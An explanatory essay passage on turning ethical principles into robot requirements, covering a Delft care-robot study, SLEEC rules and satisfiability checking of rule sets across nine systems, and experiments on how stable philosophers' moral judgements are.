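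Such errors can do great harm once software repeats them. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, in which legal errors led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that people didn't owe. The resulting settlement was worth more than $1.8 billion.

### What nurses and engineers meant by care

No comparable experiment seems to have asked several engineers to formalise the same ethical principle for a robot. The nearest evidence is a case study from Delft University of Technology. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, worked at a small Dutch robotics company on software that steers a care robot past people in corridors. The 19 people interviewed at the start included care workers, managers and medical staff, but only four robotics engineers. Landuyt compared what nurses and engineers understood by six values from the ethics of care:

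| Value | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body and unspoken signals | Detecting obstacles with sensors |
| Responsibility | Taking work off the staff | Being accountable if the system fails |
| Competence | Winning the patient's trust | Completing the task |
| Responsiveness | Making the patient feel heard | Confirming a command with a light or a click |
| Reciprocity | Having coffee together as part of care | An optional extra |
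| Justice | Not excluding older people | Building one solution for everybody |

The engineers cared about patients. One said the ultimate goal was to see whether the robot helped, but admitted that during technical development "you don't really think about [the values] that much". The project lead said the team left this kind of evaluation to the last moment because they had no set procedure for it.

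The four engineers came from one company, which began in nuclear technology and remote control, so they can't represent the profession. Landuyt says the definitions apply only to this project. The table gives one answer for each group, so it can't show how much the nurses disagreed among themselves. Some of the contrast may also come from the question, since somebody who builds machines and hears "responsiveness" will naturally think of a button that clicks. But these engineers would interpret the word the same way if a manager gave them a one-page list of values and asked them to start work.

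Landuyt then turned three of the values into technical requirements. For responsiveness, the robot must move so that people can tell where it is going. For attentiveness, its planner must treat people differently from furniture. For justice, its settings must be able to differ between a hospital and a care home.

Each requirement is sensible, but each leaves out part of the principle behind it. A robot can perfectly signal which side it will pass on and still ignore everything the patient says. For a nurse, attentiveness meant reading the patient's body. The robot navigated mainly with a laser scanner about 20 centimetres above the floor, so it mostly sensed the patient's shins.

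The requirements then needed numbers, so coming closer than 0.45 metres to a person counted as an intrusion into personal space. The robot's top speed was 0.4 metres per second and the planner planned 3 seconds ahead, so it considered at most the next 1.2 metres of the robot's path. The robot could move efficiently by sliding sideways, but people couldn't tell where it was heading, so Landuyt made it turn first.

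Landuyt also found two weights that nobody on the project had chosen. The software was based on existing code, which gave keeping to one side of a person a fixed weight of −11.0 and progress towards the goal a weight of 2.0. Landuyt concludes that the robot weighted politeness 5.5 times as heavily as efficiency, but that follows only if the two quantities are of similar size before the weights are applied. Whatever the true ratio was, it affected how the robot treated patients, and an engineer could change it only by editing the source code.

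Finally, 20 people, including patients, care staff and managers, compared the new software with the standard version. Those from the hospital mostly preferred the standard version, which made the robot move more jerkily but more predictably. Those from the care home preferred the new one, which made it curve out of their way early. Landuyt reports that the same behaviour seemed safe in the hospital and rude in the care home. The sample is small, but the finding is plausible because hospital staff are in more of a hurry. It means that an engineer who interpreted "considerate" correctly for one building could get it wrong by installing the same software in another.

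### Whether a fuller brief would remove the disagreement

One objection is that the 52 programmers disagreed only because their instructions were vague, and that they would have agreed if the researchers had told them exactly when to issue a ticket.

That is largely true. The three Australian coders' work became much more alike after they agreed on their terms, and when they used the ethical context, all seven experts in the 2021 experiment met the exact requirement they were given. Shay and colleagues also recommend that lawmakers or law enforcement bodies draft a software specification and test the programs rigorously.

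But a fuller brief removes the disagreement, because its author has already made the decisions. Suppose the programmers had received the sentence "Issue one ticket for every unbroken stretch more than 5 miles per hour above the limit." Any competent programmer would then write code that issues one ticket for the ten readings above. Whoever wrote the sentence decided to forgive the first 5 miles per hour and to treat two seconds of faster driving as one offence. In the same way, a brief that requires a delivery robot to stop whenever p exceeds 1% implies that an injury is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, even if its author did not calculate that ratio.

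Moving these decisions can be a great improvement if they go to someone with the right to make them. Robohub's account of the speed-limit study includes a warning against outsourcing the coding of law, because details that seem minor require decisions by someone with real authority to make rules. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes programmers who lack that authority but end up deciding what is legally correct, because computers enforce the regulation on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, and the regulation is often unclear. The paper argues that laws enforced by computers should be as precise as a mathematical text, and even considers making the algorithm the official law. The brief would then be the program, so its author would need to be able to both set the rules and code them.

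Precision also reduces flexibility. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that law needs some ambiguity so that people can apply a rule case by case, whereas code is always more specific and less flexible. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now question literal translation of law into code and are trying various interpretive strategies instead. An ethical principle probably needs the same flexibility. If engineers replace "do not endanger pedestrians" with "do not touch pedestrians", the rule no longer covers the woman with the walking frame, whom the original could cover even if nobody had thought of her.

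Customers often leave out requirements when they order software, and *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) treats the difficulty of capturing both the letter and the intent of the law as a case of a general problem in computer science. With delivery robots, the problem is also ethical because a mistake can affect pedestrians who didn't order the robot. A customer who gets the wrong invoicing software will usually notice and complain, but the pedestrians may never learn that a threshold of 50% was the reason the robot didn't stop.

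The people with authority also cannot write a complete brief in advance, because many of the questions come up only during the engineering. Lawmakers who set a limit of 30 miles per hour had no reason to say how to count offences in an hour of sensor readings. The Delft nurses could not have objected to a weight of −11.0 because they had never heard of it. Someone who understands the software has to notice such choices and explain them to people who don't read code.

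One way to do this is to test the condition against concrete cases. *Explainability by design* (Buriola, 2025) presents a method in which coders test their encoding of a legal text against a set of scenarios. For the delivery robot, an engineer could ask residents of the retirement community whether the robot does something wrong if it passes 30 centimetres from a woman with a walking frame. The engineer could then change the distance to 60 centimetres, or ask about a robot that has stopped and is blocking her way. The residents could answer without knowing what an occupancy measure is, and the engineer would learn whether distance was the right thing to measure.

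## Rules written by mixed teams of engineers, ethicists and lawyers

When engineers show residents a condition they have already written, the residents can only correct it. A project can instead bring in ethicists, lawyers, carers and users before anyone has written anything. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure such a team can use to produce SLEEC rules, the "if X, do Y, unless Z" rules from the first section.

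### From privacy to a rule about curtains

The example robot helps someone get dressed at home. It has cameras and speech recognition, can call a human support team, and controls the curtains. The procedure has five stages.

The team first lists the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. It then looks for a "proxy" for each principle, meaning something concrete enough for a robot to act on, and connects the proxies to the robot's capabilities. For example, consent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can obtain it through speech recognition. The team needs roboticists for this, because a rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that can't read faces. This stage ends with simple preliminary rules, such as that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

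In the third stage, the team asks which principles a preliminary rule might violate. Opening the curtains on request respects the user's autonomy, but it could expose a half-dressed person to the street. The team then decides which principle matters more in this situation and writes an exception, called a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Finally, the team examines the longer rule for new problems and, if it finds any, returns to the third stage. A refusal might upset the user badly, so Townsend and colleagues add another exception that has the robot open the curtains if an undressed user is highly distressed.

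People can reasonably object to this rule. A user with dementia might insist on open curtains and later be ashamed that the neighbours saw, and a relative might prefer the robot to call a carer. But the relative can read the rule and see what the team decided, which nobody could do with the weight of −11.0 in the Dutch care robot's software.

Townsend and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They accept that rules about privacy capture only some of what privacy involves and that no list of exceptions is complete. At night with the lights off, for instance, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anybody. They suggest that the team stop when another round would not make it more confident in the rule. But a team that has run out of ideas would also stop then, even if the rule still has problems.

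### What "unless" permits

Before software can check the rules, somebody has to write them in a formal language. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use one that is close to English. Their curtain rule is:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain
within 30 minutes unless underDressed
```

Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at a particular moment, and those that start with a small letter are measures, which the robot can read at any time.

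This is weaker than the rule with its first exception, although the two look alike. When the user is undressed, it cancels the robot's duty to open the curtains but doesn't forbid the robot to open them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, explain why readers tend to miss the difference. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add without contradiction that she might then attend remotely. They therefore define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. To forbid something in that case, the team has to add an "in which case" clause, as the original curtain rule does.

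The time limit creates another problem because, under the formal definition, only what the user is wearing when they make the request counts. Suppose a user in a dressing gown asks for open curtains at 8:00, while the robot is busy finding a shirt, and takes the gown off at 8:10. The robot must still open the curtains by 8:30, even if the user is naked by then. A nurse or a lawyer could read the rule many times without noticing this.

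The engineer also has to do some of the interpreting, even if an ethicist wrote the sentence. Troquard and colleagues note that "tells" has two meanings in the original rule, since the user tells the robot to do something and the robot tells the user why it won't. This ambiguity is easy to resolve, but they make the engineer who formalises the rules responsible for catching any ambiguity the writers leave.

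### Four kinds of logical fault

Feng and colleagues check sets of rules for four kinds of fault, which they call well-formedness issues.

Rules conflict if the robot cannot obey them all. Suppose another rule forbids the robot to open the curtains for 40 minutes after a request. Every request from a dressed user would then require it to open the curtains within 30 minutes and keep them closed for 40. Most conflicts are less obvious because they arise only in certain situations. The home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule forbids the call for four minutes if the user has fallen and doesn't agree to it. The robot can't obey both rules if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, because the deadline for the call passes before the ban ends. Calinescu and colleagues put this window at three minutes,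 but an alarm two and a half minutes after the fall would leave the robot half a minute to call.

A rule is redundant if the other rules already guarantee everything it requires. For example, one rule might require the robot to give a signal immediately after a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and another might require it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule requiring it to open them within 30 minutes of the request would then add nothing. The redundancy does no harm at first, but a team that later changes one time limit may forget to change the other.

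A set of rules is over-restrictive if it prevents the robot from doing something it is supposed to do. For example, the home-care robot is not allowed to call for help after a fall unless the user assents. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot could never call for help for an unconscious user.

Finally, a set of rules is insufficient if the robot can follow every rule and still do something unwanted. For example, the formal curtain rule lets the robot open the curtains while the user is undressed.

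To find these faults, software translates the rules into logic and uses a satisfiability checker, a program that works out whether any sequence of events could make a set of formulas true. In the first example of a conflict, the two rules become:

- For every request at time t from a dressed user, the curtains open at some time u with t ≤ u ≤ t + 30.
- For every request at time t, the curtains do not open at any time u with t ≤ u ≤ t + 40.

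The software adds a third formula, which states that a dressed user makes at least one request. The time u would now have to be inside the shorter interval and outside the longer one, which is impossible. The checker therefore finds no such sequence, and the software highlights the clauses responsible. The other faults lead to similar searches:

| Fault | The checker looks for a sequence of events in which the robot | Fault if it finds |
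|---|---|---|
| Conflict | obeys every rule, in a case where the suspect rule applies | none |
| Redundancy | breaks the suspect rule but obeys all the others | none |
| Over-restriction | obeys every rule and does something it is supposed to do | none |
| Insufficiency | obeys every rule and does something unwanted | one |

A conflict that depends on the situation is harder to detect, because the checker must find a situation from which every possible continuation breaks some rule. The software looks for cases in which one duty directly blocks another, so it can miss conflicts that arise indirectly.

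The searches for over-restriction and insufficiency also depend on people to write down what the robot is for and what it must not do. Writing these lists takes as much care as writing the rules. In one example, Feng and colleagues use a formula meant to express a privacy concern, but it describes a request from a user who is *not* undressed. They later use the same formula as an example of desirable behaviour.

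A checker also accepts any repair that removes the fault, even a bad one. Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the smoke-alarm conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This works, but it also lets the robot override users who are fully conscious, refuse help and have no fire in the house after one minute instead of four. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict without weakening anybody's refusal.

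The same thing happens in *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026), which adds SLEEC rules to FRET, the NASA tool from the first section. In their example, a nursing home forbids its robot to open windows in freezing weather, while another rule requires it to open them on request unless the resident is undressed. FRET reports that no robot could obey both rules in every situation, since a dressed resident might ask on a freezing day. As a quick fix, Mirani and colleagues let the robot open the window only when it isn't freezing. This puts the home's policy ahead of the resident's request, although giving the request priority would have passed the same check. The tool also generates test cases, 13 for this example, but it doesn't yet check for redundancy or insufficiency.

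Engineers can also introduce a fault after the rules are finished. In another example from Calinescu and colleagues, a design team makes the home-care robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. If the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, the robot calls for help after five minutes, but the rules allow only four. Software that compares the design with the rules finds this case and shows the engineers the sequence of events that leads to it.

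### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. On each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four non-technical ones. Each team wrote its rules, then met to review them by hand and agree on them. The checker's developers then ran it in one session per system, with the team present to judge the results.

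The table counts the faults that the teams accepted as genuine.

| System | Non-technical + technical people | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictions | Gaps (insufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 2 + 2 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forest-protection system | 2 + 2 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Car that makes way for emergency vehicles | 1 + 1 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
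| Patient-monitoring sensors | 2 + 2 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | 4 + 1 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factory robot | 2 + 1 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Emergency-department triage | 3 + 1 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Checker for data-processing agreements | 1 + 1 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver-attention monitor | 2 + 1 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

The checker found no rules that conflicted every time they applied, which Feng and colleagues credit to the manual review. The 20 remaining conflicts each arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures had certain values. Even 20 true-or-false measures would have more than a million combinations, so it isn't surprising that the reviewers missed some conflicts.

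Every team had left at least one gap in its rules. The teams reviewed 44 possible gaps and rejected six, sometimes after a long discussion. One question was whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. A checker can start that discussion, but it can't determine whether patients should be free to disconnect the sensors.

Of all the changes the teams made, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. The team for the emergency-vehicle car strongly affected these figures, because it started with 19 rules and added 20. The teams also had to define 15 new events or measures, presumably because some of the missing rules referred to things the vocabulary did not include.

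People seem to have recognised a missing condition once they saw a failure, as with the robot arm and its blocks. Here, the failure was a sequence of events from the checker. The 38 gaps are a minimum, because the checker can test only for concerns that somebody has written down.

The published fault totals don't agree. The table adds up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. Its table on repair effort adds up to 63, with four fewer faults for the emergency-vehicle car and one fewer for the dressing robot. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, reports 40 faults for what appear to be the same 233 rules. Even the lowest total is about one fault for every six rules.

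A more serious weakness is that the people who wrote the rules and judged which faults were genuine also co-wrote the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the checker's developers throughout the project. They still had some interest in a good result, though their rejection of six concerns suggests that they didn't accept everything they saw.

The table is weak evidence that ethicists and lawyers help. The dressing robot's team had four non-technical people and only two faults in 31 rules, while the emergency-vehicle car's team had one non-technical person and 15 faults in 19 rules. But the data-agreement checker also had a team of two, and only four faults in 26 rules. The dressing robot was already a prototype and had been the main example in the 2022 paper on the procedure, so its rules had probably received more attention than those for a car still at the design stage.

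### Whether the teams could use the checker

Feng and colleagues reported that both technical and non-technical people found the checker's explanations understandable and helpful. But Kolyakov and colleagues reported several complaints about the same version of the tool from a group of eight people, this time including a doctor and two engineers.

The tool gave them no help with the notation, so anyone who misspelled an event or forgot to define it had to guess what was wrong. When the tool found a conflict, it printed the value of every measure (25 on average in the case studies) at every moment, although only a few mattered. When it found a gap, it showed how the unwanted behaviour could happen but not which rules the team should look at.

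The developers then built a version that completes names, points out errors and leaves out irrelevant measures. For each gap, it also lists the rules that mention the events involved. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions, on different systems, and all four were faster with the new one. Average times fell by 43% for conflicts and 52% for gaps, partly because the new version completed names for them. The paper's text and table differ on which pair used which version on which systems, but the improvement is the same either way.

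The study had four people, so the averages could easily change in a larger one. Still, in the table, the philosopher was faster than the software engineer on three of the four tasks they both did with the same version. Understanding a clear explanation of a fault may take much less technical training than writing a formula.

The list of related rules was useful when it had three entries, but with nine it was little better than reading the whole set. Kolyakov and colleagues measured speed and not quality, so the results of the four-person study don't show whether the repairs were any good. For example, the fastest way to resolve the smoke-alarm conflict is to delete the ban on calling for help, but this also removes the user's right to refuse. A newer tool uses a language model to help people understand and debug such rules.

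### A rule that four experts reviewed

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, expect ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and other experts to write SLEEC rules together. They describe the resulting rules as consistent and free of conflicts, even before any formal analysis. The 20 conflicts that remained after manual review in the nine systems suggest this is too optimistic.

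The same researchers' larger study, of the rehabilitation robot, involved only people from computing. De Sanctis and colleagues chose their four reviewers by convenience sampling, meaning they asked people who were easy to reach.

The reviewers disagreed about the clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. The team had linked it to the principle of autonomy, and two reviewers agreed. Another considered it a legal requirement that did not promote autonomy, and the team adopted this minority view. The label doesn't change how the robot behaves, but it could matter if the team revises the rules later. The team might weaken an autonomy clause to serve another principle, but it has much less freedom to weaken a legal duty. A lawyer could have told the team whether the law required the clause, and an ethicist might have pointed out that the clause can meet a legal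 requirement and also promote autonomy.

A more practical problem appears in the rule for exercise sessions. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
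3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues use the logical definition from Troquard and colleagues, under which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. As a result, the robot doesn't always alert a nurse when an exercise causes a physical problem, though most people would assume it does. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee on the last one, the first exception doesn't apply, so the third doesn't count. After a minute, the robot shows the next exercise.

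This is partly deliberate, because De Sanctis and colleagues wanted the robot to try encouragement before it interrupted a session, and they say that its ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems. They don't discuss a patient who does everything the robot asks and gets hurt. The reviewers generally considered the rules correct and effective. The 750 simulated situations could not reveal the problem either, because the expected answers followed the same logical definition.

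This project is the closest of these studies to a team of engineers working alone, but it can't be compared with the nine mixed teams because it had only nine rules and the researchers did not publish a count of the same kinds of fault. No study appears to have given the same robot to a mixed team and to a team of engineers and compared the results. Calinescu and colleagues believe that non-technical people tend to propose technically infeasible rules and that engineers tend to overlook subtle points, but they offer no measurements.

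The nine systems show only that rules can contain logical faults even when ethicists and lawyers help write them. Engineers working alone might have left more gaps, because they might not have considered, for example, who can see through a window. They might also have produced fewer conflicts, because they would have had fewer concerns and so written fewer exceptions.

For this reason, a simple count of faults could favour the worse team. The one-line rule "open the curtains when the user asks" has no exceptions and cannot conflict with anything by itself. The checker would find a gap in it only if somebody on the team had considered that the user might be undressed.

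## What ethical training adds and whose judgement a robot should follow

An ethicist seems more likely than an engineer to think of the undressed user at the window. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon makes a broader case for ethical knowledge in *Building Moral Robots* (2019), which examines the pitfalls that programmers and roboticists face when they build machines meant to act morally.

### Gordon's argument

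The argument has four steps:

1. Building such a machine involves ethical decisions.
2. People need ethical knowledge to make these decisions well.
3. Researchers and programmers in the field generally lack this knowledge.
4. They therefore make "rookie mistakes", which they could avoid if somebody taught them the necessary ethics.

An engineer who programs a delivery robot to stop only when it is at least 50% sure that the shape ahead is a person has made an ethical decision, whether or not the engineer saw it as one.

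In the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *What is a moral machine?*, Pär Segerdahl describes two of the rookie mistakes. One is to treat a famous set of bioethical principles as the whole of ethics. The best-known set is respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A programmer who checked the medicine robot against these four might think it met every ethical requirement once it knocked, brought the right drug and treated all patients alike. But the Dutch nurses counted having coffee with a patient as part of care, so they would probably think something was missing.

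The other mistake is believing that a computer can discover ethical principles by analysing enough individual cases. A program that learned from ordinary drivers would learn to break the speed limit. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, a short paper from a project on ethical robots, uses the same example to explain why common practice isn't necessarily ethical.

According to Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, many philosophers, like beginners, build their theories from intuitive reactions to cases. Philosophers are supposed to discard reactions they have reason to distrust, which a program that simply averages people's answers doesn't do. But a programmer who hopes to derive principles from cases is at least using a method that philosophers would recognise.

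Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, share Gordon's worry. They warn that, without consulting each other, computer scientists may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory and philosophers may produce theories too abstract to implement. For their survey, two philosophers and a computer scientist classified 49 papers, describing 48 systems, by ethical theory. After several rounds, they still could not agree on four of the papers and labelled them "ambiguous", so either those systems or the borders between the theories are unclear.

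The team also sent its classifications, which covered technical features as well as ethics, to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed and 12 proposed changes, most of them minor. The team changed details for only four papers. Those who replied therefore seem to have understood their systems much as the philosophers did. This is slight evidence against widespread confusion, but authors who had read little ethics may have been less likely to reply, and a correctly labelled system can still implement its theory badly.

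### What vehicle engineers said about their own ethics

Interviews provide better evidence of what engineers know about ethics. For *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland for about an hour each. The experts worked on self-driving cars or in closely related fields such as traffic control and robotics. When the interviewers asked about their personal moral framework, only one described a structured approach that drew on formal education. Eleven traced their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing, often their parents or religion. Another thought that people mostly just know what is right.

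This supports Gordon's claim that engineers generally lack ethical training, at least for this group. But Gordon was writing about people who set out to build moral machines, and they may have read more philosophy than someone who programs traffic lights.

Most of the 24 noticed ethical problems despite their lack of training. Fifteen mentioned collisions, and six of these thought the kind of dilemmas philosophers discuss would be too rare to take seriously. Others raised issues that had little to do with crashes. One pointed out that some cars film everything around them and send the recordings abroad. Another expected people to move further from their work once they could do something else on the way, which would change how society is organised. An ethicist who knew about self-driving cars only from the philosophical literature on crashes could easily have missed that.

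Twelve of the experts agreed that programmers or designers like themselves would bear some moral responsibility for how the cars behave, while five said they personally bore none. One of those who held the manufacturer responsible objected to blaming a 23-year-old programmer just out of school, who might fear being fired for speaking up.

Many of the experts also said that their own moral framework should not determine how a car plans its movements. They wanted somebody else to supply an ethical framework, and Milford and colleagues recommend that it be clear and simple. But such a framework would still leave engineers with more to decide than the experts might hope. An engineer given the rule "Do not endanger pedestrians", for example, would still have to decide how close to a pedestrian the car may drive.

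### Philosophers' judgements and the order of the cases

A course in ethics teaches people theories and how to argue about them, but two experiments suggest that it may not make their judgements about particular cases more reliable.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. One pair came from the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and in Push, someone saves the five by pushing a man into its path. People who saw Push first tended to judge the two acts alike, while people who saw Switch first were more likely to judge Push worse. The order shifted the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups'.

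The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm somebody as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

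The follow-up tested expertise under more favourable conditions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, and the other was either Push or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

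People rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The table shows the share of people who gave both of their cases the same rating.

| | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
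| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists shifted the most, but this comparison included only 99 of them, and their difference from the other philosophers was not quite statistically significant. The main comparison, between philosophers and other academics, had enough participants to detect fairly small differences but showed none. The delay and the instructions roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the shift. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment shifted no less than the rest.

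The participants also chose between two programmes for dealing with a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody, so both would save 200 on average. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first question described the outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% when it described them as people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

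A nursing home approving a robot's route could make the same mistake. "The robot makes 97 trips in 100 without startling anyone" sounds better than "the robot startles somebody on three trips in 100", and these results give no reason to expect an ethicist on the committee to be less susceptible. As a simple precaution, the home could show half of the committee one wording and half the other. If the two halves disagree, the wording may have influenced their answers.

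### How much of the case for expertise survives

Rini argues that the earlier experiments were a poor test because the cases were familiar to philosophers but not to the comparison groups. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years can remember an answer, while a newcomer has to work one out, so the two groups weren't doing the same task. This is a fair point about the comparison, but it makes the shift among philosophers more puzzling, because someone who simply remembered an answer would give it whichever order the cases came in.

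Rini's other point, which matters more for robots, is that training might make philosophers better at using their intuitions, even if it does not improve the intuitions themselves. She cites John Rawls, who wanted moral theories to rest on "considered judgements", which are confident, stable judgements about cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life. Whether a robot should enter a bedroom after knocking is much closer to such a case than the trolley problem is.

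The 2012 result about double effect was the best evidence against this second kind of expertise, because philosophers who used their intuitions well would not accept or reject a principle based on the order of two examples. But the 2015 experiment didn't replicate it. Philosophers accepted the doctrine 59% of the time after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. They did shift on another principle, about whether it is worse to harm somebody face to face, depending on whether they had read about a push or a trapdoor. The evidence that philosophers' judgements are unstable is therefore strong for cases but mixed for principles.

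Later work found a small advantage for philosophers that may not be real. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of misleading wording. In one case, a man on a pier could make a noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it if the sentence ended with the swimmers "being saved" than if it ended with the fisherman "being killed". The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers in this case, but it swayed both groups in a version of the disease problem. Over all five cases, the difference between the groups was not significant. When a reader asked, the researchers acknowledged that the shark result would also lose significance after a correction for the number of tests.

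Other evidence also suggests that philosophical training is useful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, and in which philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. A project could use that skill when an engineer says, for example, that by accepting the robot, a patient has agreed to everything it does. However, people who reason well may be more likely to choose philosophy in the first place.

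None of these experiments compared philosophers with robot engineers or asked anyone to write a requirement. In the 2015 experiment, the typical time per case also ranged from about half a minute to just over a minute and a half, whereas a project team can argue about a rule for months and then watch what the robot does. Gordon's second step is therefore plausible if ethical knowledge means knowing the theories and recognising bad arguments. The step has much less support if ethical knowledge means giving more trustworthy verdicts on cases than an engineer would.

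### What 46 experts said about a crash

How engineers reach their verdicts matters if ethicists' verdicts aren't clearly better. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports on crash scenarios that 46 vehicle experts discussed, 24 of them in the project's Swiss group. Thirty-three of the experts had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten had more general experience in AI or automation, and three worked for regulators.

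In the first scenario, a car comes round a blind bend and has to hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls onto the road, and the car can either hit it, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers asked what the car should do and then changed the details, for instance by adding people, saying that somebody was pregnant or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

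| Response to the changed details | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their answer in both scenarios | 8 |
| Changed it only for the two pedestrians | 6 |
| Changed it only for the boulder | 2 |
| Wavered without committing to a new answer | 11 |
| Kept their answer in both scenarios | 13 |
| Did not give a usable answer | 6 |

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, ten to the rules of the road, and ten to who was responsible or had accepted the risk. Eight of them would not let the car swerve onto the pavement, no matter how many people were in the car or how young they were. They argued that the occupants had chosen to travel by car, while the pedestrian had not agreed to any risk. One applied this even to children in the car, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them.

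A philosopher would recognise most of this. The distinction between accepting a risk and having one imposed is a standard topic in ethics, and these experts reached it without much formal training. A philosopher might also have asked two questions that the published answers don't address: whether a passenger who was never told how the car would behave has accepted any risk, and whether parents can accept a fatal risk on a child's behalf.

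The experts also used knowledge that an ethicist would lack. One argued that a car should steer towards a single person and away from a group, because a group's movements are harder to predict. Counting lives would support the same choice, but this expert's reason was technical and would no longer apply if prediction improved. Another warned against letting a car leave its lane in special cases, because the programmer would "soon run out of lists" of exceptions.

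Milford and colleagues describe the six experts who gave no usable answer as evasive, but some of them may have been correcting the question. One said that steering and braking are continuous, so the car might brake in time. Another objected that the car had more than two options and should spread the risk according to several principles. They were avoiding the moral question, since the scenario ruled out any escape. But an engineer who accepted the scenario and built a planner that chose between two victims would build a worse planner than an engineer who insisted on modelling the brakes.

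The study can't show whether engineers reason better or worse than anyone else, because it had no comparison group. The interviewers tried to change people's minds and used different prompts for each person, so the number who changed their answer is weak evidence of how stable their views would be at work.

### When the ethicists disagree

Gordon considers the disagreement among ethicists a harder problem than the rookie mistakes, because more education won't remove it. Even engineers who study philosophy will find that utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists disagree about which theory is right. He proposes that robots be firmly prohibited from clearly immoral actions and use several ethical approaches for everything else, so that no single theory biases the result.

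Prohibitions are a sensible place to start, because people who hold different ethical theories often condemn the same acts. They agree less on the exact wording of a prohibition. Hurting patients for no reason is wrong under every theory, but a robot that gives injections hurts them for a good reason. If an engineer forbids every action that causes pain, the robot can't give injections.

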